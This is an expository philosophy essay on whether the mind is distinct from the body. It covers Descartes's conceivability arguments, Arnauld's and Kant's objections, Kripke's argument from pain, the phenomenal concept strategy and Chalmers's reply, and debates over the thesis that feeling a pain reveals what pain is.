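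Whether she can doubt that the man exists depends partly on how she is thinking of him, so it isn't a fact about him alone, like his height or his voice. She can think of one man as her father and as the man in the mask without realising that they are the same person. In the same way, the woman with the toothache may be certain of how it feels and doubt that she has any nerves, even if the ache is an event in her nerves. It doesn't help to claim instead that she introspects her aches but never her brain states. If an ache is a brain state, she does introspect a brain state, though she may not know that it is one.

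Some writers deny that Descartes made this mistake. Doyle, in *Cartesian Dualism Does Not Commit the Masked Man Fallacy*, traces the charge to Antoine Arnauld, one of Descartes's first critics, and names Paul Churchland and Gary Hatfield among those who have revived it. Doyle rejects their claim that the argument relies on mere ignorance of the body. *Descartes' Dualism* (2020) objects that critics have examined Arnauld's version of the argument in the *Discourse* rather than Descartes's own.

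Descartes had noticed the gap by the time he published the *Meditations*. In the Second Meditation, he asks whether the bodies he is supposing not to exist might be the same thing as the self he is aware of, and answers that he does not know. In the preface, he says that the passage in the *Discourse* followed the order of his own perception, not the order of the actual truth.

### Conceiving the mind without the body

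The argument Descartes meant to rely on is in the *Sixth Meditation*. It starts from what he can clearly and distinctly understand, and he thinks such understanding demands much more than the ability to doubt something.

1. God could create anything exactly as I clearly and distinctly understand it.
2. I clearly and distinctly understand myself as something that thinks and is not extended in space, and a body as something that is extended and does not think.
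3. So God could make me exist without a body.
4. If one thing could exist without another, they are two things.
5. So I am not my body.

God need not actually separate them, and Descartes thinks it doesn't matter how he would do it.

The masked man case is no objection to this argument, because whether one thing could exist without another depends on the things and not on how anyone thinks of them. If the masked man is the woman's father, not even God could make one exist without the other. So if Descartes really could exist without his body, he is not his body. The difficulty is getting from what he can conceive to what is possible, and for this he needs God. He told Arnauld that, if he had wanted only ordinary certainty, he could have finished the proof in the Second Meditation, because people generally accept that things are as they perceive them. But he had raised the possibility that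 he goes wrong even about what seems most evident, so he first had to show that his maker was no deceiver.

The *Sixth Meditation* also has an argument that does not depend on God. Any body has parts, but Descartes can find no parts in his mind, and he thinks his mind would lose nothing if he lost a foot. He says this alone would be enough to show that the mind is completely different from the body. But someone can fail to find parts in a thing that has them, just as Armstrong's theatre audience fails to see a head that is there. The example of a foot also favours his argument, since people who lose part of the brain often lose some mental abilities.

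### Arnauld's triangle

The theologian Arnauld asked how Descartes could tell that his conception of himself left nothing out. Descartes published Arnauld's objections with his own replies, and both are in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*.

If someone draws a semicircle and joins both ends of its diameter to any other point on the curve, the result is always a right-angled triangle. Arnauld imagines a man who is certain of this, and who clearly and distinctly understands that the triangle is right-angled. But the man doubts Pythagoras's theorem, that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two, or even denies it because some fallacy has misled him. If he reasoned like Descartes, he would wrongly conclude that God could create a right-angled triangle to which the theorem did not apply. In the same way, Descartes might clearly understand himself as a thinking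 thing and still be wrong to suppose that being extended is no part of his nature.

Arnauld adds that geometers think of a line as length without breadth, though no length exists without breadth. Perhaps Descartes has likewise thought of only one aspect of himself. It also does not help that he can conceive of a body that does not think, because people who hold that the mind is a body do not hold that every body is a mind.

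Descartes replied that Arnauld was asking too much. Adequate knowledge of a thing includes all its properties, and nobody but God can know that he has it. Descartes claimed only that he understood the mind as a complete thing, meaning a substance whose attributes are enough for him to recognise it as a substance. The triangle's relation to the squares on its sides is not a thing in this sense. He added that the man can understand the triangle without thinking about the squares, but cannot clearly understand it as lacking the relation that the theorem describes. Descartes, by contrast, thinks he can understand his mind while denying that it has any of the attributes of a body.

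This is the better part of the reply, because leaving something out is different from positively excluding it. But the man in the example does deny the theorem, and he thinks he sees the matter clearly. Descartes has to say that the denial is confused. We know it is, because someone found a proof, but before then a careful geometer might have felt no confusion. If thinking and being extended are connected in an equally hidden way, Descartes might feel just as clear about denying the connection. To rule that out, he would need to know that his idea of himself leaves out nothing relevant, which is very close to the adequate knowledge he says he can do without. Some philosophers now claim that people have something like this knowledge of their experiences, through revelation.

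Vaidya (2025), in *Conceivability, possibility and essence*, considers another reply on Descartes's behalf. Pythagoras's theorem holds on flat surfaces but not on curved ones. On a globe, the equator and two lines of longitude a quarter-turn apart form a triangle with three right angles and three equal sides, so the square of one side cannot equal the sum of the squares of the other two. Perhaps, then, the man was conceiving of something possible. Vaidya finds this reply initially plausible, but thinks Arnauld has a powerful answer once we ask what is essential to the triangle across all geometries.

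### A thing that thinks

Descartes's conclusion also includes the claim that he is a thinking substance, something that has his thoughts and can exist by itself. Arnauld did not question this claim, but Descartes admitted to him that nobody perceives a substance directly. People perceive attributes, such as understanding or doubting, and infer that something has them.

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and writer of aphorisms, doubted whether anyone was entitled to be certain of an "I" that does the thinking. He suggested that people should say "it thinks", as Germans say "it flashes" when there is lightning, without supposing that some "it" does the flashing. In his view, Descartes can be certain that thinking is going on, but already says too much with "I think". Bertrand Russell made a similar remark in 1912 about looking at his table. He wrote that what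 is certain at once is that someone is seeing a brown colour, not that he himself is seeing it.

Lichtenberg's version may say too little. In 1978 the English philosopher Bernard Williams objected that thoughts without a thinker do not combine properly. Suppose there is a thought that it is raining, and a thought that the window is open. We have reason to expect the thought of a wet carpet only if the two thoughts belong together. If a woman in Leeds has one and a man in Lisbon has the other, a wet carpet will occur to neither of them. Something has to connect thoughts that belong to the same mind, but it need not be a soul. The connection could be that they occur in the same brain. Some of Descartes's critics, in *Objections VI and Replies*, went further and suggested that what he called thinking might be only the motion of a body.

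Immanuel Kant gave a fuller diagnosis in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in a chapter on what he called the paralogisms, faulty inferences that he thought arise naturally from reason. One of them runs roughly as follows. Whatever can be thought of only as a subject, and never as a feature of something else, is a substance. A thinking being can think of herself only as the subject of her thoughts. So she is a substance.

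Kant thought that this argument uses "thought of as a subject" in two senses. The general principle is about objects, things that people can come across and keep track of over time. The claim about the thinker is only about the word "I". She can put "I think" in front of any of her thoughts, whatever is doing the thinking. Kant illustrated the difference with elastic balls, which pass on their motion when they collide. A series of substances might pass on their thoughts in the same way, together with the awareness of having had them. The last substance would then take all those thoughts to be its own, though no single substance had thought them all.

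In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant accepted that anyone can distinguish herself, as a thinker, from things outside her, including her own body. But he argued that she does not learn from this whether she could be aware of herself at all if there were no such things. I think this is the best short answer to the Sixth Meditation, because it grants that Descartes can distinguish his mind from his body in thought, but leaves him needing a further reason to conclude that the two can exist apart.

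### Pain without a mask

A dualist can give up the thinking substance and still hold that experiences are something more than the physical. Descartes made little use of pain in proving that mind and body differ. He called it a confused way of thinking that arises because the two are so closely joined. If they were not, he would notice an injury as a sailor notices damage to his ship, without feeling pain. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) bases a new version of the Cartesian argument on pain.

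Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, identifies Kripke's targets as U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart, David Lewis and David Armstrong, who in the 1950s and 1960s held that pains and other sensations are brain states or processes. The usual example was that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Kripke admitted that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres and used their firing to stand for whatever physical state turns out to correspond to pain.

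Many identity theorists held that pain just happens to be a brain state, as Benjamin Franklin happened to be the inventor of bifocals. Kripke thought this comparison was a mistake. Someone else could have invented bifocals, so "the inventor of bifocals" could have picked out a different person. But "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are what Kripke called rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation in which they pick out anything. If both terms pick out one thing, they can't pick out different things in any possible situation, so an identity theorist has to say that neither pain nor C-fibre firing could occur without the other.

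When Jones is in pain, it seems that his brain could have been in exactly the same state without his feeling any pain. Kripke thought it "plainly inadmissible" to agree that this is possible and still say that the pain is the brain state. An identity theorist therefore has to explain why it seems possible although it isn't.

This kind of explanation works well for heat. Heat is the motion of molecules, and by the same reasoning it could not have been anything else. Yet people feel that it might have turned out to be something else. Kripke suggests that they are thinking of the sensation by which they recognise heat. There could have been creatures who got that sensation from something other than moving molecules. Their situation would seem to them just like ours, but they would not be feeling heat. So the real possibility concerns the sensation and not heat itself, which can exist without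 anyone feeling it, as it does in a fire with nobody near it.

The woman at the magic show is in a similar position. If the masked man is her father, he could not have been anyone else, but someone else could have worn the mask. In the same way, something other than heat could have produced the sensation of heat.

If C-fibres could fire without anyone feeling pain, they could fire without any pain occurring. And if a woman felt exactly as she does when she is in pain while her C-fibres were idle, she would be in pain. She recognises heat by the sensation it causes, but she does not recognise her pain by some further feeling it causes, so the explanation that works for heat does not work for pain.

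Kripke also presents the argument as a story about God creating the world. To make heat, God only had to set molecules moving. Making creatures who feel heat was a separate task. To make C-fibres fire, he only had to make creatures with the right kind of nerves. But it seems he could then choose whether they would feel the firing as pain, as a tickle or not at all. If he could, pain and C-fibre firing are not the same thing.

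Some identity theorists reply instead that a brain state counts as a pain because of what it does, such as responding to injury and making people wince, and that the same state could have done something else and so not been a pain. Kripke found this absurd. He asks readers to consider whether a particular pain they once had could have existed without being a sensation at all. Most people will agree with him that it could not, though the case is less clear for someone who thinks of the pain as a pattern of activity in the brain.

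Kripke's argument is better than the argument from doubt partly because it has no premise about what people are certain of. He relies on the no-gap thesis only in its felt sense. Strong illusionists will reply that a person could make all the same judgements as someone in pain without being in pain. For Kripke, she would not then be in the same position as someone in pain, because he counts the pain itself as part of that position.

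He argued that one familiar way of explaining the appearance of possibility is unavailable, but he accepted that this does not rule out others and did not claim to have refuted physicalism.

### One state, two concepts

Most physicalists who accept this have looked for another explanation in how people think about their experiences. David Papineau, one of them, says that most contemporary materialists accept that people have special phenomenal concepts, but hold that these refer only to material properties, which other concepts also refer to.

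A physicalist who gives this reply grants the dualist that zombies are conceivable, and that Mary could not have worked out in her black-and-white surroundings what red looks like. But two concepts can refer to the same thing, and a person who has both may be unable to tell this just by thinking. If our concepts of pain and of a certain brain state are like this, it will always seem that the brain state could occur without the pain, even though it can't.

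Brian Loar's version, published in 1990, became the model for later ones. A hiker can recognise a certain sort of cactus, and think of it as "one of those", without knowing any botany, while a botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same species. Loar thought that people's concepts of their own experiences are recognitional, like the hiker's concept. But the two cases differ in an important way, as Chalmers (2006) explains in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*. The hiker recognises the cactus by how it looks, which is a different property from being that species. If she recognised pain by a second property in the same way, the dualist could ask whether that property was physical. Loar therefore held that people recognise pain, and think about it, through the pain itself.

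Loar agrees with Kripke that pain has no appearance separate from pain itself. But he denies that two concepts of the same thing can be distinct only if one of them picks it out by such an appearance. The scientific concept of pain is about nerve cells, while the recognitional concept includes no theory, so nothing in either would lead a person to the other.

Papineau compares a phenomenal concept to a quotation of the form "That state: ---", in which the experience itself fills the blank, much as it does in Chalmers's direct phenomenal concepts. But in Papineau's version, the state that fills the blank can be a brain state, even though a person who thinks of it by using it will not think of it as a brain state.

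Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) works this out in most detail. When someone thinks about water, it does not matter which brain cells the thought involves, provided that they have the right causal connections to water. But it does matter when she thinks about her present pain using a phenomenal concept, because the thought contains the pain and is about pain for that reason. Balog uses this to explain why the dualist's arguments are so tempting. The concept picks out pain directly, without a description, so it contains nothing that could contradict the idea of a physical duplicate who feels nothing. It also gives its owner a substantial grasp of pain, since there is something it is like to think the thought. That grasp does not depend on information about what pain does, so no amount of such information will seem to explain pain.

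Once chemists know how H2O behaves, it makes no sense to suggest that water is some other stuff that merely accompanies it. But it still makes sense to suggest that pain merely accompanies a brain state, even when the neuroscience is complete. Similarly, Carruthers and Veillet argue in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that however much a person learns about the brain, she can still think that all of it might be true and *this* feeling absent. On Balog's account, she could still think this even if pain were a brain state, so her being able to think it does not count against physicalism.

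The reply also has a bearing on a more general argument, which Chalmers defends. Let P be the complete physical truth about the world and Q some truth about experience, such as that someone is in pain. Balog gives a simple version:

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P without Q is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers recommends arguing from what people can know or conceive to what is possible, and from there to what exists. Descartes argues the same way in the *Sixth Meditation*, but he uses a mind without a body where Chalmers uses zombies, and he appeals to God where Chalmers does not. Physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts deny that conceivability is a guide to possibility when one of the concepts works as Balog describes. In *The Abolition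 of Phenomena* (2023), she notes that illusionists accept the link between conceivability and possibility. They keep physicalism by denying that Q is ever true.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers thinks that no reply of this sort can succeed, whatever it says about phenomenal concepts. Let C be the claim that people's phenomenal concepts have the special feature, such as containing the experience they refer to. For the reply to work, the physical facts must explain why C is true, because otherwise C is one more thing that physics doesn't explain. C must also explain what Chalmers calls our epistemic situation with regard to consciousness, meaning which of our beliefs about it are true, and how justified and informative they are.

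Chalmers then asks whether a being could conceivably be physically just like us although C was not true of it.

- If so, there is a gap between the physical facts and C, just like the gap between the physical facts and pain. The physicalist has explained one mystery by means of another.
- If not, C is true of zombies too. But zombies do not share our epistemic situation, so C cannot be what explains it.

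Chalmers lets the physicalist describe the concepts without mentioning experience. Otherwise zombies would lack them by definition, which would unfairly settle the question against the physicalist.

Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the claim that zombies do not share our situation. He supports it with a zombie twin of Mary. When Zombie Mary first sees a tomato, she may learn to sort red things from green ones and may come to think "I am in this state now", but she does not learn what red looks like, because nothing looks any way to her. He also imagines two zombies arguing over whether consciousness exists. He and the physicalist agree that in our world the person who says "yes" is right, but in the zombies' world it seems to be the one who says "no". Finally, he thinks that Mary's belief that she is having a colour experience has something close to Cartesian certainty, whereas there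 is a strong intuition that Zombie Mary's belief does not. So the case against physicalism again includes a difference in certainty, this time between two people's beliefs rather than between a mind and a body.

One physicalist reply is that Mary learns less than she seems to. Some philosophers compare phenomenal concepts to "now" and "here". A prisoner with a complete timetable of the day's events may still not know what time it is now, yet he is not missing any fact on the timetable. Perhaps Mary was missing only a thought of this kind, which Zombie Mary could have too. Chalmers gives what seems to me a good answer. An outside observer who knew all the objective facts would have nothing left to learn about what time it is for the prisoner. But someone who has never seen colours can know all the physical facts and still not know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato.

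Another reply is that Zombie Mary learns more than she seems to. She has no experiences, but she may have other states that she knows about in exactly the way we know about our experiences. In earlier work, Balog suggested that when a zombie calls itself conscious, it says something true about its brain. She also imagined people called Yogis, who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though those states have no feel. Chalmers objects that a Yogi who enters a new brain state learns only that this sort of state is this sort of state. He allows that someone might conceive of zombies with an inner life as rich as ours but of another kind. But people ordinarily conceive of zombies as having no inner life, and he needs only that to be conceivable.

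In her 2012 paper, Balog describes C in two ways and agrees with Chalmers that each description does only one of the two jobs. In the language of experience, people have concepts that contain the experiences they refer to. This explains what Mary learns, but no account of the brain will make it intelligible why it is true. In the language of the brain, people have concepts that contain certain neural states. Science can explain this, but it does not make it intelligible that Mary learns what red is like. Balog holds, however, that the two descriptions describe the same fact, and that the explanation stops where the language changes. Her account predicts this, because the language of experience uses phenomenal concepts.

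Chalmers thinks the physicalist's most reasonable option is to accept a gap of this kind, but that the appeal to concepts then gives her no support. If she has some other reason to think that a gap in explanation need not be a gap in reality, she doesn't need the theory of concepts, and if she has no other reason, the theory does not supply one. Balog answers that the theory does more than deny the dualist's principles, because it explains how they could be false and still look true. She adds that Chalmers relies on those same principles when he treats the new gap as a threat, and she calls the result a stalemate. Malatesti (2011), in *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts*, also concludes that the dilemma does not advance the debate. Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, argues that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies cannot share our situation.

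Balog is right that a draw is enough to defend physicalism against an argument that was meant to refute it. But a physicalist who wants a reason to believe that the woman's ache is a brain state needs another argument, since a dualist can accept everything Balog says about phenomenal concepts except that the state inside them is physical. She thinks the choice will depend on which theory is simpler and explains more overall, rather than on an experiment. One thing to be explained is how an ache can make someone reach for a painkiller if physical causes are already enough to move her hand.

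## Does feeling a pain reveal what pain is?

A physicalist can be as certain as any dualist that her tooth hurts. She only has to add that the hurting is something in her nervous system, and that she cannot learn this by feeling it. Her certainty counts against physicalism only if she could also learn what pain is by feeling it. In that case, if pain were physical, she could tell from the feeling that it was. Descartes needed a similar claim to answer Arnauld.

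According to the thesis of revelation, anyone who has an experience can know what that experience is. Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, holds that the philosophical case against physicalism depends on this thesis. If revelation were true and pain had a physical nature, people could discover that nature by introspection, which they plainly can't. If revelation is false, he thinks, scientists will have to find out what experience is, and philosophers have no grounds for saying that it isn't physical.

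One reason to doubt revelation is that people recognised water long before they knew its chemistry. But pain may differ from water, because people recognised water by its effects on them, such as how it looked and tasted. Another liquid could have had the same effects, so they were certain only by everyday standards, and it is no surprise that they couldn't work out the chemistry. The woman with the toothache does not recognise her pain by a further feeling that it causes, as Kripke pointed out. This shows only that she is aware of the pain itself. She might still be unaware of something that makes it a pain, and a believer in revelation has to rule that out.

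### All of it, part of it, or enough to recognise it

Stoljar (2006), in *The Argument from Revelation*, explains the thesis with an itch in his toe. If revelation is true, he has only accidental facts left to learn about the itch, such as whether someone else has had a similar one. By contrast, he could know that there is a diamond in his pocket, and be able to pick out diamonds at the jeweller's, without knowing any chemistry.

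Stoljar separates revelation from two weaker claims. One is that a person who has an itch can know that she has it. The other is that she knows what an itch is in the ordinary sense, in which most people know what diamonds are. Neither implies that she knows the essence of an itch. Knowing that essence also wouldn't be enough for her to know that she has an itch, since the essence doesn't include the fact that she in particular has one.

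Liu (2019), in *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*, gives the most careful statement of the thesis. Someone who has an experience with phenomenal character Q is in a position to know a truth of the form "Q is X", where X defines what Q essentially is. "Being triangular is having a three-sided closed shape" is a truth of this kind. "Being triangular is having whatever shape makes something a triangle" is also true, but nobody could learn from it what a triangle is. The person may have to pay attention to the experience first, and X may be hard to put into words. Perhaps she can say only that pain is *this*, but on Liu's account "this" stands in for a rich understanding that she has and cannot express.

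Knowledge of an essence can also be partial. Someone who knows only that a sister is a sibling knows part of what it is to be a sister. Cortesi (2023), in *The Thesis of Revelation in the Philosophy of Mind*, sets out Goff's terms for these degrees of knowledge. A concept is transparent if it reveals the whole nature of the thing it stands for, translucent if it reveals part, and opaque if it reveals none. If the woman's concept of pain is transparent, she can know everything that makes her ache a pain. If it is translucent, she may know that feeling like this is part of pain's nature, but not know the rest. If it is opaque, she can only recognise the feeling when it comes back, as people recognised water before they knew any chemistry.

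### The argument from revelation

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but they come to this:

1. By feeling pain, a person is in a position to know the essence of pain.
2. If physicalism is true, the essence of pain is physical or functional (a matter of what pain does).
3. So if physicalism is true, a person who feels pain is in a position to know a physical or functional truth that says what pain is.
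4. Nobody is in a position to know such a truth just by feeling pain.
5. So physicalism is false.

Most physicalists accept the second premise. The fourth is hard to deny if the truth in question is about nerve fibres since, as David Lewis remarked, "making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!"

If pain is defined by what it does, it is less obvious that feeling a pain fails to reveal what pain is, since everyone knows that injuries cause pain and that people in pain try to stop it. Some functionalists define pain by these common beliefs. Liu replies that people do not learn them all just by feeling pain. A headache, for example, does not reveal any bodily damage. Feeling pain may reveal that it makes one wince and want it to stop, but biting a lemon or hearing a loud fire alarm does the same, and neither is a pain. So the functionalist's definition either includes things the sufferer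 cannot learn from the feeling or fails to pick out pain.

The argument depends most on its third step. A physicalist can ask why someone who knows the essence of pain must know it *as* something physical. *¿Puede la revelación servir de punto de apoyo al antifisicismo?* (Miranda-Quiroga 2025), a Spanish article on whether revelation can support the case against physicalism, quotes an answer from Martine Nida-Rümelin, one of revelation's main defenders. She argued that someone who grasps one property through two concepts should be able to see, without further research, that the concepts always apply together. For example, a geometer can reason from the definition of a circle by its constant distance from a centre to the definition by its constant curvature, but nobody can reason from "it feels like this" to "C-fibres are firing".

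Liu adds that two such definitions of pain would conflict. The firing of nerve fibres has a complicated structure, whereas people notice no structure in many simple sensations. Lewis thought that if people know the whole essence of a sensation, as revelation holds, and find no structure in it, then it has none.

Goff also connects revelation with certainty. His 2017 book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality* defines revelation as the claim that, when a person attends to an experience, its complete nature is apparent to her and she knows that it exists "with certainty (or something close to it)". He calls this status super-justification and believes that revelation explains it. Another possible explanation is that the woman's belief contains her ache, as Chalmers and Balog suggest, which would make the belief true whatever the ache is made of. Her near-certainty that she has the ache is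 therefore poor evidence that she knows what it is.

The argument also has a gap, which Stoljar identified in 2018 and Miranda-Quiroga presses. It is directed at physicalists who say that pain *is* C-fibre firing, but others say only that C-fibre firing makes it the case that someone is in pain. On their view, a person could know what pain is without knowing what underlies it, just as a person can know exactly what a game of chess is without knowing whether the pieces are wood or plastic. Goff accepts that grasping the essence of a property need not include grasping what underlies it. He has his own reason to accept this, because he thinks that human experiences may be made up of simpler ones that nobody notices. He still maintains that revelation rules out the second kind of physicalism too, but after this concession he needs a further argument.

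### Lewis's compromise

The best-known discussion of revelation is by Lewis (1995), a physicalist who rejected it. In *Should a materialist believe in qualia?*, he called it the identification thesis and thought it belonged to folk psychology, the theory of the mind that people tacitly use every day. As he understood that theory, the felt qualities of experience enable people to recognise and imagine experiences of the same type, produce responses such as pleasure and disgust, and lie behind judgements of similarity, such as that two colour samples nearly match. According to the theory, people also identify these qualities, in the sense that they know exactly what they are.

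No physical property could meet this last condition, since nobody learns about neurons by having a toothache. Lewis was a materialist, so he dropped the condition and kept the rest. He concluded that felt qualities exist but are "imperfect deservers of the name". He inferred from physicalism that something was hidden from him, and offered no evidence for this from introspection. Goff similarly infers from revelation that physicalism is false. The argument shows only that physicalists of this kind must give up revelation. Whether to reject physicalism or revelation depends on the independent support for each.

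Lewis did allow that people have a weaker sort of knowledge of their experience. Suppose a woman sees a man, Fred, climb out of her neighbour's window with a television. She knows of Fred that he is a burglar, but she doesn't know who he is. In the same way, Lewis thought, a person may know of a certain physical property that it is what her experience is like, without knowing which property it is. This fits the physicalist's picture of the toothache very well.

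Lewis thought he was giving up very little, but Robert Adams replied in *Qualia* (Adams, 1995) that Lewis had eliminated "much too much". Adams had argued that physicalists could escape his argument for God's existence only by denying felt qualities altogether. Anyone who thinks that knowing exactly how pain feels is the same as knowing exactly what it is will side with Adams.

### Goats and diamonds

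Stoljar agrees with Lewis that revelation and physicalism conflict, but sees no reason to believe revelation. In *Lewis On Revelation* (Stoljar, 2005), he observes that ordinary people think the average goat feels pain but do not think it is a potential "metaphysician of pain". He allows, though, that a goat might somehow be in a position to know things it will never know.

Lewis took the fact that so many philosophers find revelation obvious as evidence that it belongs to folk psychology. Stoljar suspects that they instead find it obvious that people in pain know something about their pain, and perhaps that they know what it is in the ordinary sense. He thinks a principle about essences is unlikely to be obvious. Lewis also cited Kripke as seeming to rely on revelation. Stoljar thinks Kripke needed only the claim that a person who understands what pain is knows that it is *this* experience,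 which is the kind of knowledge the woman has about Fred.

Stoljar's best argument breaks revelation into two steps. Someone who has a pain understands what pain is, and someone who understands what pain is knows its essence. The first step is plausible if "understands" has its ordinary sense. But understanding a thing in that sense does not generally bring knowledge of its essence, since someone can understand what a diamond is without knowing its essence. Lewis wondered whether understanding the relation of part to whole might bring such knowledge, and he may have been right, since it is hard to imagine a scientist discovering what being a part consists in. So a defender of revelation has to show that pain is like that relation rather than like diamonds. Kripke's contrast between pain and heat doesn't establish this, because pain can differ from heat and still have a nature that people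 need science to discover.

The argument also counts against some forms of dualism, which its defenders may not want. Suppose a dualist says a toothache is a state of an immaterial soul. The woman can't learn that by feeling the ache either, so by the same reasoning the dualist is wrong. Stoljar thinks the argument would work against every theory of what experience is except the view that experiences are basic and distinct from everything else. Cortesi accepts that conclusion and calls it natural. But Descartes held that the mind is a thinking substance, so if he used revelation to refute physicalism, he would have to worry that it might also refute his own view.

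Unlike Goff, Stoljar thinks physicalists gain little by rejecting revelation. Philosophers have long objected to behaviourism, which identifies pain with behaviour, by imagining a perfect actor who behaves exactly as if he were in pain but feels nothing. The objection is good, and one can make it without knowing the whole essence of pain. If so, the argument from zombies does not rely on revelation either, and physicalists still have to answer it.

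### Partial revelation

In *Revelation and Physicalism*, Trogdon accepts a modest form of revelation. Part of what it is for an experience to be painful is that whoever has it feels a certain way, and anyone with the phenomenal concept of pain thinks of pain in that way. So the concept reveals part of pain's nature, but pain could have other essential features, including physical ones, that the concept leaves out. The premise that feeling pain reveals its essence is plausible if it means only part of the essence, but then it doesn't follow that the feeling would reveal any essential physical features pain has. That inference is stronger if the premise means the whole essence, but there is no evident reason to believe the premise in that form. Trogdon notes that Arnauld made much the same complaint about Descartes.

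Goff had already replied that partial revelation would be enough. Every part of a wholly physical nature is physical, so whatever part of pain's nature the woman knows, she ought to know it as physical. Trogdon answers that people can know a fact under one description without knowing it under another. Someone who believes that Superman can fly may not believe that Clark Kent can. In the same way, the woman may think of a physical feature of her pain simply as feeling like this.

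Trogdon thinks this reply would work even if she knew every essential feature of pain. Liu would object that she does not know the essence of pain in the required sense, because she has only referred to it, not defined it. They disagree about whether one property can have two definitions that no amount of reasoning could connect. The examples of triangles, circles and sisters make this seem impossible. But as Trogdon observes, people introduced many mathematical concepts by defining them. Nobody introduced the concept of pain that way, so it is risky to assume that what holds for triangles must also hold for pain.

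Although Trogdon rejects the argument, partial revelation still causes trouble for physicalists who use phenomenal concepts to explain the apparent gap between pain and the brain. A natural explanation is that pain and the brain state seem different because phenomenal concepts reveal something essential about pain, while scientific concepts often don't. But these physicalists must then explain why phenomenal concepts are revealing. The simplest answer is that pain by its nature feels a certain way and people think of it in terms of that feeling. They can't give that answer, because they set out to explain the gap by what is special about the concepts rather than about pain.

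Trogdon considers several substitutes. If the concept of pain just points to pain and means "that", it reveals nothing about pain's nature. A concept that only places seeing red in relation to other experiences, as closer to seeing orange than to seeing green, leaves out how red itself looks. Balog and others propose that the concept contains the experience. Trogdon objects that, if physicalism is true, every human thought about neurons contains neurons, yet people can think about neurons without knowing that neurons have nuclei.

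This last objection is not quite fair, because Balog thinks a thought about pain refers to the pain by containing it, and a thought about neurons does not refer to neurons that way. But Trogdon's worry remains, because a person can refer to a Chinese character by copying it between quotation marks while knowing nothing about what it means. Balog avoids the difficulty by holding that phenomenal concepts only seem to reveal something about the nature of experience, so she has to explain why they seem to.

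### Why revelation seems true

*Revelation and the intuition of dualism* (Liu 2021) defends Lewis's claim about folk psychology against Stoljar. Liu argues from people's reactions to certain sentences about experience that revelation is part of an implicit conception of experience, a body of tacit knowledge that guides ordinary judgements. People can have this conception without the word "essence", just as they can know without it that a sister is a female sibling. Liu also thinks dualism is so tempting because people tacitly assume revelation, dimly see that it conflicts with a physical account of pain, and conclude that pain is not physical.

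If this is right, many people are dualists for a reason, but that reason is only as strong as the case for revelation. Liu (2020), in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, argues that the best explanation of why people believe revelation may be that it is true. She divides the thesis into two claims: that a person who has an experience is in a position to know what it is like, and that in knowing this she knows the essence of the experience.

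Liu's main opponent is Derk Pereboom, who suggests that introspection may systematically misrepresent experiences as having felt qualities that they lack. Liu asks what this misrepresentation is. If it is only a false belief, it is unclear how anyone formed it, since people normally get the concept of a felt quality by having an experience with that quality. If it is another experience, that experience also seems to have a felt quality, and Pereboom needs another misrepresentation to explain it. Pereboom says that the series ends in a mere belief, but Liu doubts that such a belief could produce the original illusion.

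These are serious difficulties for illusionists, but not for physicalists who accept the first claim and reject only the second. Liu explains why people believe the second claim by pointing out that experience does not present pain as anything other than how it feels. Anyone with the concept of essence will therefore tend to judge that how pain feels is its essence. But people would make that judgement even if pain had a hidden nature, since that nature would not show up in the feeling. Her explanation therefore does not support the claim.

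### What introspection leaves out

Miranda-Quiroga gives two arguments against revelation. The first targets Goff's claim of near-certainty. To know the nature of her experience, a person must judge that it belongs to some type, and she can misclassify it. Infallibility faced the same problem. The problem applies to Goff because he combines revelation with near-certainty, but not to someone who claims only that people who classify their pain correctly thereby know what it is.

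The second objection is more damaging. If an experience reveals its whole essence, introspection should leave no essential facts out. A buzzing sound and a vibration felt in the hand are somewhat alike, and many philosophers take such likenesses to be essential to the experiences. Antonin Broi, whose argument Miranda-Quiroga takes up, considered two accounts of these likenesses. If the sound and the vibration share a component, people should be able to find it by introspection, but they don't. If each experience has a position in a space of possible experiences, then hearing a single note should put someone in a position to know how it compares with every other note, including those she has never heard. *Essence, Revelation, and Physicalism* (2021) defends a qualified version of revelation against Broi, which suggests that the unqualified version is hard to defend.

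Causal powers raise the same difficulty, and here Goff states the problem himself:

1. If revelation is true and experiences have some causal powers essentially, introspection would reveal that they do.
2. Revelation is true.
3. Introspection does not reveal this.
4. So experiences have no causal powers essentially.
5. If they have none essentially, they have no effects.
6. So experiences have no effects.

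The conclusion is epiphenomenalism, according to which the woman's ache plays no part in her reaching for a painkiller. One can avoid it by rejecting the fifth line. If things have their powers only because of laws of nature that could have been different, pain could make people wince even though doing so isn't essential to it. Goff mentions this reply but finds its view of laws implausible, as do a growing number of philosophers who think that a thing's powers come from its nature.

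Hedda Hassel Mørch rejects the third line. She thinks anyone who reflects on pain can see that it makes people try to avoid it, unless something interferes. Goff finds it conceivable that pain could attract some odd creature that feels it. He admits the idea feels absurd, but thinks this is because the creature would be so irrational, not because pain must repel. He points out that nobody finds it absurd that red and green experiences might swap effects, although colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pains.

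Mørch suggests that an ideal reasoner might see a connection between pain and avoidance that ordinary people miss. Goff objects that a physicalist could then say the same about pain's physical nature. He proposes instead that pain is one aspect of a larger property, pain+, which also has aspects that nobody can introspect. On this view, pain helps cause avoidance only in combination with these hidden aspects. He accepts a restricted form of revelation, on which feeling pain reveals only those essential features that don't involve another property the person has not grasped. He concedes that this solution is not entirely satisfying, because nobody has any positive idea of what the hidden aspects are. Miranda-Quiroga suspects that the solution is ad hoc.

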